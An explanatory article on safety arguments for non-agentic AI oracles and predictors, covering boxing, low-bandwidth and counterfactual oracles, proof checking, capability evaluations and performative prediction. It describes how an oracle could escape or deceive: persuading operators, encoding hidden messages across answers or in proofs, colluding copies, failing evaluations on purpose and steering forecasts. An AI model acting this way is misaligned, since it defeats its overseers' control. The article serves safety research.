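# Capability-limited and motivation-limited safety arguments for non-agentic AI

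## What non-agentic AI is, and two reasons for thinking it safe

Non-agentic AI is AI designed to predict or answer questions rather than to pursue goals by acting. A weather model is non-agentic, while a program that books flights, or one that edits and runs code until a test passes, is an agent. Many worries in AI safety concern agents. A capable agent may deceive its operators, gather resources or avoid shutdown, since these steps help with almost any goal. A system that only answers questions might offer much of the benefit with less of that danger.

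The literature uses several names for such systems. An *oracle* is an AI whose only intended action is to answer questions. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the calculator as a narrow example, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*. A *tool AI* works out an answer or a plan and displays it for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps does with a route. A *predictor* is a trained model that assigns probabilities to statements, events or continuations of text. One example is an email filter that rates a message as 97 percent likely to be spam.

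These names overlap. "Oracle" describes a system's output, which may come from a plain calculation or, as Bostrom allows, from a rational agent that can act on the world only through its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

### Displaying a plan and executing it

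Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a sharper distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant passage, which circulates as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes both as programs that start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports the calculation in a readable form, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well on P.

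Google Maps fits the description of a tool. It scores routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, and the driver can change the settings or take another road. Karnofsky argues that programmers can write software that displays its results instead of acting on them wherever they can separate the scoring from the action, and that most software of the time already allowed this.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* gives a starker example. Somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, which are to kill all humans or to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool prints both and its users choose the second.

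Karnofsky's proposal contains two separate claims about safety. One is that the tool executes nothing. The other is that no part of the program is an instruction to maximize P by means of the display, so that users have no reason to expect deliberate trickery, although the program may still misread a question and rank a bad option first. Armstrong shows how the claims can come apart. Somebody has to define a good summary. If the programmers score a summary by whether people later agree that it was good, the program will favor summaries for their effect on readers, and it will do so without ever executing a plan. (Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wrote a separate *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which takes up the danger of the plans themselves.)

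### What training pushes a model to do

A programmer can read a route finder's source code and check that no line maximizes anything by influencing the user. This check doesn't work for modern AI systems, because their behavior depends on a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers, so an argument that such a system lacks goals is largely an argument about its training.

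The *training objective* is the quantity that the procedure is designed to improve. When lower is better, engineers call it a *loss*. The procedure runs the model on an example, computes the loss, slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this very many times.

The usual loss for a predictor is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose 70 percent of messages of a certain kind are spam. A filter that gives each one a 0.7 probability of being spam has an average loss of 0.61, while an overconfident filter that gives each one 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76.

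*Next-token prediction* applies the same loss to text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To produce text, ordinary software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Language models acquire most of their knowledge through training on next-token prediction. They also learn less welcome patterns, because people write to persuade, sell and mislead, and a model has to capture how they do it to predict their text well.

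In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the model produces outputs, something scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Formally, the aim is to maximize the expected value of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is a reward and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. This reward depends on what the program's moves led to, whereas the loss on a fixed set of old emails doesn't depend on any effects of the model's outputs.

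Developers of today's chatbots use both methods. The models first learn to imitate human text and then receive rewards for answers that people approve of (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). LawZero is a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that either stage can give a model goals that nobody specified. Imitation may copy human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding approval favors outputs that manipulate the evaluator, of which flattery is a mild example. On this account, a commercial chatbot is a poor example of a predictor even if it only answers questions. LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on a deployed answer's effects on the world.

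### The two arguments

The two arguments concern only harm that the system itself steers toward. Suppose a hospital asks a predictor whether a new drug is safe. The arguments cover the case where the predictor slants its answers about this drug and many others because the slanted answers lead to some particular result. They don't cover a wrong answer caused by thin trial data, or a correct answer to a poisoner who asks which drug leaves no trace. Bengio and colleagues likewise exclude from their safety argument mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, misuse by people, and the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

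These are large exclusions. Someone who misuses an oracle can do great damage even if the oracle works exactly as its makers intended and has been proven to have no hidden goals.

An *affordance* is an action open to a system, such as sending text, running code or moving money. *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to choose outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. Here, "motive" and "inclination" are looser words for the same tendency and don't imply that the system feels anything.

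The **capability-limited argument** runs as follows:

1. A system can steer the world into a given harm only if its affordances and its competence are together sufficient to bring that harm about.
2. The affordances and competence of this system are not sufficient.
3. Therefore this system will not steer the world into that harm, whatever its goals.

The **motivation-limited argument** has a different premise in the middle:

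1. A system steers the world into a given harm only if something in the system selects outputs for their harmful effects.
2. Nothing in this system selects outputs for their harmful effects.
3. Therefore this system will not steer the world into that harm, whatever its abilities.

Both arguments are valid, and the first premise of each is close to true by definition. The hard part is establishing premise 2 for a real system.

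Neither argument needs the other. A system may be unable but inclined. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as a way of restraining a dangerous AI by allowing it no action except answering, and they warn that most oracles will be motivated to gain more control over the world. The restriction leaves the motive where it was. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, offer a human comparison: a person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent, has no affordances and cannot act on the world. (Many real patients can still move their eyes, and at least one dictated a memoir by blinking, so the comparison also suggests how narrow a useful channel can be.)

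A system may also be able to act but not inclined to. Steve Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that a properly designed oracle would not use an internet connection even if it had one. He considers this disinclination the first layer of protection and the box around the system only the second.

A fact that undermines one argument may leave the other intact. If an engineer gives a predictor access to email, the capability-limited argument loses a premise but the motivation-limited argument is unaffected. If researchers find that the predictor has a hidden objective, the reverse is true. In practice, though, ability and inclination can affect each other. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* remarks that enough intelligence can lead to affordances and goals "trivially". Goals do not follow trivially, since skill at prediction does not by itself give a system a preference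 about what happens. The claim is more plausible for affordances, since a system with a goal and great skill at persuasion could talk its operators into giving it more of them.

### From Bostrom's two methods to LawZero's three pillars

The division goes back at least to Bostrom's book, which sorts ways of controlling a superintelligent machine into two groups. One group, *capability control*, limits what the AI can do. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists its main forms: boxing (minimizing contact between the AI and the outside world), stunting (limiting its faculties or its information), tripwires (secret tests that trigger a shutdown), and incentive methods (arranging the environment so that the AI benefits from cooperating). The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) describes the aim as an AI that cannot threaten people "whatever its motivations might be".

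*Motivation selection* instead shapes the AI's motives. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four varieties. Designers can state the goals or rules explicitly (direct specification), limit the AI to modest ambitions (domesticity), give it a procedure for working out what to value (indirect normativity), or start from a system with acceptable motives and enhance it (augmentation). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since made a similar distinction between option control and motivation control.

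Bostrom's groups do not match the two arguments exactly. He counts incentive methods as capability control, but they work only on a system that has goals. Motivation selection means choosing a machine's motives, but a tool or a pure predictor should have none. A participant in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion noted that something with strong cognitive abilities that "isn't like an agent" fits neither group well, and might count as capability control only because the book assumes that smart things are agents.

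Later accounts split "capability" in two. In testimony to the US Senate, Bengio (2023) named four factors that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, misalignment (a failure to act as intended), raw intellectual power, and the scope of a system's actions. Intellectual power and scope of action had both been part of Bostrom's "capability". By March 2026 the scheme had become an account of agency itself. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero paper, rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

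- **Affordances** set the scope of available actions. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send email and execute code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others, and to favor behavior that fits the preference. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
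- **Intelligence** is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and reasoning.

The argument starts from the idea that removing any one pillar (intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness) substantially lowers the risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in one direction rather than another. LawZero wants to keep intelligence high, so its design restricts affordances and tries to remove goal-directedness. This gives up the easiest form of safety, which is to build a system that isn't intelligent enough to be dangerous, and makes the safety argument depend heavily on the claim about goals.

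Under the definition of goal-directedness, Fornasiere and colleagues say, a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss has no goal, but one whose makers double the weight on one class does have a preference. Suppose 70 percent of the spam filter's messages are spam and the engineers double the penalty for missing spam. The reported probability of spam that gives the lowest average loss then rises from 0.70 to about 0.82, so the filter leans toward calling messages spam. But "goal" is a strong word for this, because the filter doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

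A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* raised the related objection that one could train a model merely to classify chess moves by quality, and only the decision to label its outputs "moves" would make it a chess-playing agent. The objection shows that whether a model acts as a predictor or an agent can depend on what people connect it to. It is less convincing as an argument that goals are only a matter of labels, because "quality" in chess means helping to win, so the goal was already in the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues concede much of this for language models. They count a language model as free of goals when it models a body of text, but say it easily acquires goals from further training or from the software around it.

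### Kinds of inability and kinds of missing motive

A system with few affordances and a system with little competence are both unable to do certain harms, but they need different safeguards. Boxing aims to limit a system's affordances. Everyone who handles the system must maintain those limits, since a single engineer can undo them in an afternoon by connecting the model to a payment account. The limits are also never complete. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a system in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, still has the affordances that come from talking to its human operators.

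Stunting aims to keep a system's competence low. This limit holds even if someone carelessly connects the system to the internet, just as a pocket calculator with internet access can still only do arithmetic. Unlike the other routes to safety, stunting also gives some protection against misuse, because a system that has no knowledge of chemistry cannot help a poisoner, whereas a brilliant oracle could even if it were boxed. But stunting makes a system less useful. An AI meant to find new drugs, for example, cannot be kept ignorant of biochemistry. Bostrom thought it hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe and still have something worth using, and warned that a strong AI might infer a great deal from scraps of information.

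An AI can also lack motives in two ways. In the simpler case, it has no goal at all. Fornasiere and colleagues compare their ideal predictor to laws of physics such as gravity, which pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. Karnofsky's tool has no goal either.

The other kind is a goal that does not concern the world. A commenter under *Tools versus agents* describes a mathematical oracle that receives axioms and a statement and searches for a proof or disproof. Its score is 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of computing cycles, in an idealized virtual machine, before the correct output appears. After each problem the system returns to its initial state. The program optimizes hard and may even rewrite itself, but no event outside the virtual machine improves its score. The commenter calls it safe mainly because it has no information about the outside world, which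 is a capability-limited reason. The motivation-limited reason would still apply if the program were given an encyclopedia, provided that "cycles" and "correct" kept their mathematical meaning.

A goal that concerns the world can be mistaken for one of this kind. For example, an oracle with the goal of answering questions helpfully could pursue it by nudging people into asking easier questions, even though the goal sounds as modest as the proof-finder's. Karnofsky noticed that some proposals for oracles involved such a "wish" to answer, and thought that designing it might be as hard as designing a fully benevolent AI. To show that a system's goal is harmless, its developers must say precisely what the goal is and then check that training produced that goal rather than a similar one. Showing that a system has no goal doesn't require them to specify one, but they must rule out every goal that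 training might have produced by accident.

| Argument | Main premise | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-limited | The system cannot bring about the harm | A complete list of its affordances; determined attempts to draw out dangerous skills that fail | A new connection to the world; an overlooked channel, such as persuasion of its operators; more competence than the tests revealed |
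| Motivation-limited | Nothing in the system selects outputs for their harmful effects | A training process with no signal from the effects of answers; inspection of the model's inner workings; answers that stay honest when a false one would change events | A goal that arose by accident in training or through imitation of people; answers that shift according to what they would cause |

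## Limits on what the system can output and do

The strictest form of the capability-limited argument does not depend on the AI's motives or on any limit to its intelligence. Restricting an oracle's answers might keep people safe however intelligent it is, and even if it wants to escape its box. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a version of the paper mentioned above, builds a model on these pessimistic assumptions. Nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily it could manipulate people, and a design that is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder ones.

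### An oracle that wants to escape

In the model, a person asks a question and the oracle responds once, picking one output from the set *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Each ordinary output ends the episode with some reward. The output *e* leads, by whatever route, to the oracle's release, which brings the highest reward it can get. If the best honest answer earns 0.99 and release earns 1, the oracle picks *e*.

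Making the oracle more accurate doesn't help, because no answer is worth as much as release. A better box doesn't help either, since the oracle in this model already affects the world only through its answers. The output *e* could be an argument, a bribe, a threat, or advice that looks sound but leads to release months later. The only assumption about *e* is that at least one such output exists, which is plausible if the oracle writes essays but hard to believe if it can only answer yes or no.

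Designers can change the reward so that *e* is no longer worth sending, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, or remove *e* from the outputs the system can send, as in the low-bandwidth oracle.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The designers write a list *L* of permitted answers, and the oracle must pick one of them. It would still prefer *e*, but *e* isn't on the list, so its best option is the listed answer with the highest reward. The designers set the reward so that this is also the most useful answer.

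In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, *L* is a list of companies and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. The reward is (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1), where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's actual rank. With 32 companies, naming the best one earns 1, the second best earns 30/31, or about 0.97, and the worst earns 0.

The designers also have to know that *L* doesn't contain *e*. If the list is short, they can read it, and a company's name is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. If the oracle answers in its own words, they can't read every possible answer in advance. For this case, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only shorter messages.

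When designers limit how much information an oracle can output, they have to either fix the length and timing of its answer or include them in the count. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so a message of exactly 5 bits can take 2⁵ = 32 forms. A rule that permits every message shorter than 6 bits permits 63 messages, counting the blank one, because it also allows messages of fewer than 5 bits. If the oracle can also choose when to reply, and the reader can tell 32 different moments apart, the timing adds another 5 bits.

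The length of an output is also a poor guide to harms other than escape. A wrong "yes" to "Is this drug safe for children?" is only one bit long, but it could hurt many people without bringing the oracle any closer to release. The list therefore supports the capability-limited argument only for escape, and the designers have to make the argument again for every other harm they care about.

An oracle limited to five bits of output can still be useful. For example, it could tell a funder which of 32 research proposals is the most promising. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another proposal picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The judges don't need to define success beforehand, since a sufficiently capable oracle could predict what they will think of the results. Much expert advice consists of choosing among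 existing options, which a low-bandwidth oracle could do well.

Some questions are unsuitable even with a short list, because people read the answer and act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would score best had the oracle stayed silent is also the one that scores best when the oracle gives it. In symbols, with ∅ for a blank answer and *o*′ ranging over *L*:

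arg max E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(*R*(*o*′))

Suppose an oracle is asked which company's stock will rise most next week. Without the oracle's influence, company A's stock would rise by 3 percent, company B's by 2 percent and all the others' by less. If being named adds half a percentage point, naming B would raise its gain to only 2.5 percent, so A remains the best answer. But if being named adds five points, any company less than five points behind A will come first once the oracle names it. The oracle then gets the maximum score for naming any of them, and is deciding the outcome more than predicting it. Even an oracle that can send only five bits could have considerable power over such a market.

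### Many short answers make a long one

People usually ask more than one question, and two hundred answers of 5 bits each carry 1,000 bits. Someone can get an entire program out of an oracle that answers only yes or no by asking whether the first bit of the program is 1, then asking about the second bit, and so on.

If the oracle's reward depended on what happened many questions later, it could split a dangerous message across a series of answers that each look harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next output, and the episode ends once that output is scored. The oracle then gains nothing by sending part of a message that a later answer would complete.

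The oracle's motives don't matter when it gives a single answer from a safe list, but when it gives a series of answers, the safety argument requires that it want nothing beyond the current episode. No restriction on the list can ensure this. Whether a system trained on episodic rewards cares only about those rewards depends on its training. The capability-limited argument alone therefore covers only one short answer, and anything longer also needs a premise from the motivation-limited argument.

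Running two oracles at once raises the same difficulty. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle then chooses from 32 answers, all of them safe on their own. But people read the two answers together, and nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. One of these pairs may be *e*. Both oracles would gain from release, so each has a reason to send its half. If they are copies of one program, they may not need to communicate, because each can work out what the other will do.

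Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a question to be split between two oracles if people can score the first answer before they start the second oracle. For example, in a search for one contaminated well among 1,024, in 32 districts of 32 wells each, the first oracle names a district. Inspectors test the water there, and the oracle receives its reward and shuts down before a second oracle names the well. The condition fails if a doctor asks one oracle for a drug and another for the dose, because nobody can score the drug until a patient has taken some amount of it. Both rewards are then undecided at the same time, so the oracles can collude.

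An ordinary chatbot's answers far exceed these limits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token reply can carry up to about 16,600 bits.

| Answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 |
| Two such items | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,000 tokens, with two natural choices for each | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 |
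| 1,000 tokens, with 100,000 choices for each | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 16,600 |

The last row is an upper bound, and nearly all of those replies are gibberish that a reader would notice. The row above it is a more realistic guess at how much information an oracle could send in fluent prose without arousing suspicion, and it is still 200 times the 5-bit limit.

A filter that blocked all but one in a million possible replies, without regard to their meaning, would reduce the information a reply can carry by only about 20 bits. To make long replies safe, a filter has to recognize the dangerous ones, so safety then depends on whether the filter is more intelligent than the oracle.

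### Boxes and the people who read the answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analyzed confinement more broadly in *Thinking inside the box* and treated an oracle's barriers and its operators as parts of one system. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list the main controls from this literature. For physical control, operators can keep the machine in a secure room and give it no robot arm or other device for moving things. To control information, they can restrict the oracle to yes-or-no answers, run it inside a simulated world where they can watch what it does, or reset it after every question.

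Resetting the oracle between conversations erases its memory, which is meant to stop it from manipulating users over many conversations. This helps less if the oracle has a long-term goal, because each fresh copy has the same goal and may be able to guess what earlier copies did, much as two oracles running side by side can guess each other's half of a message. An episodic reward is instead meant to remove the oracle's reason to plan across conversations.

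Containment has also failed in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Those agents had tools, whereas an oracle that only prints text has fewer ways to escape.

Even a perfectly boxed oracle can influence the outside world through the people who read its answers. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, the 2012 paper describes how an oracle might offer an end to poverty, war or disease, guess each person's weaknesses, and play on rivalries between institutions. "Genuine altruism is no defence against this", according to the passage, since an altruist may be the person most moved by an offer to cure disease. Selecting staff carefully protects somewhat against bribery but very little against a good argument.

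Armstrong and O'Rourke mention experiments in which one person played an oracle and tried to talk another person, playing its supervisor, into releasing it. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. This is weak evidence about AI, because the experiments were informal and the supervisors had much less to lose than real ones would. But they do show that one person can sometimes persuade another to do this using only text, and an oracle at least as persuasive as a person could sometimes do the same.

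An oracle's affordances include whatever its readers can be persuaded to do. Operators can limit these by choosing readers who have no power to release the oracle, such as people who don't know the password. But those readers can still repeat the oracle's argument to a colleague who does know it, or act on the oracle's advice at work. For example, an oracle can affect patients by advising their pharmacist, or a whole country by advising its finance minister.

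### Proof checking as an output filter

A theorem prover can filter an oracle's mathematical output without being cleverer than the oracle, because a simple program can check a proof even when finding it takes great intelligence. Sarma and Hay explain that a proof in such a system must proceed strictly from formalized axioms so that the software can verify each step. Engineers use theorem provers for critical programs and for hardware, where mistakes are expensive.

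To use the filter, people write down a precise statement. The oracle searches for a proof and sends it to the checker, which is ordinary software with no intelligence of its own. If every step is valid, the checker displays "accepted", and the people then know that the statement follows from the axioms. The oracle cannot deceive them about this theorem, even if it wants to.

A few conditions apply. The checker must have no exploitable bugs, since a hostile oracle would look for a file that makes a faulty checker accept an invalid proof. The oracle must not be able to add its own axioms. The formal statement must also mean what people think it means. If someone accidentally defines "prime" to include 1, the oracle may give valid proofs of statements that are false of actual primes. When the theorem is about a computer program, this last condition becomes the problem of checking code against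 a specification.

Sarma and Hay contrast theorem provers with computer algebra systems, which scientists use to solve equations and work out integrals. Computer algebra systems have known flaws and don't necessarily prove their answers. Ordinary users run into these flaws by accident, but Sarma and Hay worry that a more general AI could exploit them deliberately, giving answers that are hard to verify as part of a plan its user doesn't see. They therefore recommend combining the two kinds of software so that the answers come with proofs.

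The text of a valid proof can still carry a message, because any theorem has a huge number of valid proofs and the checker accepts them all. If a proof has 40 variables and the oracle can name each one with any of 1,000 words, the names can carry about 400 bits. If the proof also contains 20 lemmas (intermediate results) that could come in any order, their order can carry another log₂ 20! ≈ 61 bits. The oracle could also add comments or unnecessary steps. None of this affects whether the proof is valid, so checking the proof confirms the theorem but doesn't limit how the text could affect a mathematician who reads it.

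Software can remove some of this freedom by deleting comments, renaming variables in a standard way and sorting the lemmas. The oracle still selects which proof to give. The only complete remedy is to show people the verdict and destroy the proof, but mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true.

Showing people only the verdict still lets the oracle send one bit per question. The oracle can't get a false statement accepted, but it can pretend it failed to prove a true one. If a government asked it to prove or refute a thousand statements about the security of ciphers, it could settle only the ones that suited it. Every accepted result would be true, but the selection could still mislead. People should also choose the statements themselves, since an oracle that proposes its own theorems can encode a message in its choice.

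AI systems already produce enough formal proofs to make such a filter practical. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The filter's main limitation is that it only works on questions that can be settled by proof. Most people would want an oracle for questions that no set of axioms settles, such as whether a drug is safe or which company will do well.

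### Inability through lack of competence

The limits so far restrict what a system can send. A system may also be harmless because it isn't good enough at anything dangerous, and the evidence for this comes from *capability evaluations*. An evaluator chooses tasks that represent a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer or talking volunteers into ignoring a rule, gives the model instructions and perhaps some tools, and counts how often it succeeds. Persuasion is among the most important skills to test in an oracle, because an oracle affects the world mainly through its readers.

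A model that completes a task in an evaluation is able to do it, but a failure shows only that the model didn't complete the task with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Evaluations therefore put a lower bound on a model's ability, whereas the capability-limited argument needs an upper bound.

A model can fail every test of a task by chance and still be capable of succeeding occasionally. If its true success rate were 3 percent, it would still fail 100 attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so an evaluator who sees 100 straight failures can only just rule out that rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At the same rate, someone who later makes 100 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

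These figures also apply only to the conditions tested. The success rate can rise with a better prompt, a little extra training on the subject, or a scaffold (ordinary software that queries the model repeatedly and acts on the answers). A model that recognizes a test may also fail on purpose. Evaluators are less likely to underestimate a model if they try harder to make it succeed than they expect any real user to try. If it still fails after experts have spent months coaching it and have trained it on the task itself, the claim that it can't do the task becomes fairly convincing, though only for the methods people have tried so far.

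Ability can also increase suddenly. If a model completes each step of a five-step harmful project half the time, it finishes the whole project in 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, of attempts. If a new version completes each step 90 percent of the time, it finishes in 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A developer who tested only the whole project would see a model that nearly always failed, followed by one that usually succeeded. Testing each step separately would give more warning.

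New versions come quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. Each factor is uncertain, and they put their total at the lower end of published estimates. They also say nobody can confidently predict how compute will translate into ability, so a developer can't use the figure to predict when a particular inability will end. But it does suggest that a test result from two years ago is weak evidence about today's models, since effective compute would have grown about a hundredfold since then.

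AI systems can already do some things they once couldn't. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent case in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, that let a user with few privileges gain more. A program trying to escape a sandbox would look for this type of flaw, so a sandbox that was adequate for a model that was poor at hacking may be inadequate for its successor.

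Even a verdict on a model that never changes grows weaker with time. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the money that buys 100 attempts today will buy 1,600 in two years. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success on the same budget rises from about 10 percent to about 80 percent. (Part of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms, and an old model may not benefit from all of them.)

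A short list of answers remains reliable as oracles improve much better than an estimate of *K* does. If people have read all 32 entries of *L* and are right that none of them could free the oracle, a more capable oracle can't make those entries more dangerous. The true length of the shortest dangerous message also depends on the readers and not on the oracle's skill, but people have to estimate it from messages they have seen, which weaker systems wrote.

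## Training that takes no account of an answer's effects

If designers score an oracle's market forecasts against what happens after people have read them, the oracle has an incentive to move the market so that its forecasts come true. Shortening its list of permitted answers doesn't remove that incentive. A motivation-limited design changes the scoring or the training so that the system gets no reward for the effects of its answers. The design can then leave the system's intelligence and the length of its answers unrestricted.

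### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change which roads drivers take. A forecast can also make itself false, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, and sometimes that is its purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness in time to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that predictions are performative whenever they concern people, which is roughly right for forecasts that people act on but a little too strong in general, since a forecast nobody uses changes nothing.

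Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the risk of a run on a bank. If the estimate is low, most depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.1. If the estimate is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.99. The AI will be right whether it announces 0.1 or 0.99. Each forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that the announced probability equals the probability of the event once people have read the announcement.

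The two forecasts are equally honest, but announcing 0.1 has an expected log loss of −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or about 0.325, while announcing 0.99 has an expected loss of about 0.056. The loss is lower because a near-certain run is easier to predict than one that will probably not happen. A system that minimizes its loss on actual outcomes, and can foresee how depositors will react, will therefore announce 0.99 and cause the run, even if it has no motive to harm the bank.

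Log loss and squared error are *proper scoring rules*. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

Without that assumption, the best-scoring forecast may not even be a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose probability of a run, after a forecast of *p*, is

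*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected log loss, 0.325, but the forecaster gets the lowest expected loss, 0.252, by announcing about 0.97. The actual probability of a run is then about 0.94, so the best-scoring forecast helps cause the run and overstates its probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the usual case. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it expresses complete certainty about some outcome, and in their simulations errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast's influence is bounded, but no rule can guarantee this for questions with three or more possible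 outcomes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) suggests paying the forecaster a fixed sum regardless of the outcome and penalizing it if an audit finds that it misreported. That could work for a human expert with a salary to lose, but Chan admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. The auditors would also need some independent estimate of the true probability.

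Whether a real system would exploit its influence depends on how it learns. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. To use numbers that fit their formula, suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the published forecast is 50 percent, and each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. If a model forecasts 70 percent, the coin will land heads 74 percent of the time. If engineers retrain the model on those outcomes, it will forecast 74 percent, and the frequency of heads will rise to 74.8 percent. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the frequency will converge at 75 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

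A model that minimizes squared error while accounting for its own influence would announce 83 percent. Heads would come up only 77 percent of the time, but the coin would be more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining doesn't produce this exaggeration because each round treats the previous outcomes as fixed, and so never rewards the model for having influenced them.

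Stable forecasts can still do harm. Both forecasts for the newspaper's bank are stable, and retraining could settle on either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges on the forecast with the highest expected loss. A good track record also doesn't show that a forecaster doesn't influence events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that actively shape events even though no feasible computation can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes. Evidence that a predictor isn't steering events therefore has to come from something other than its accuracy, and the obvious place to look is its training.

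### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence. It starts from the same pessimistic model as their low-bandwidth oracle. A question goes through these steps:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes an answer *o*.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It might do so one time in a hundred.
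3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a sealed copy, waits until the true value of *F* is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, the reward is

*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*(*F*, *o*)

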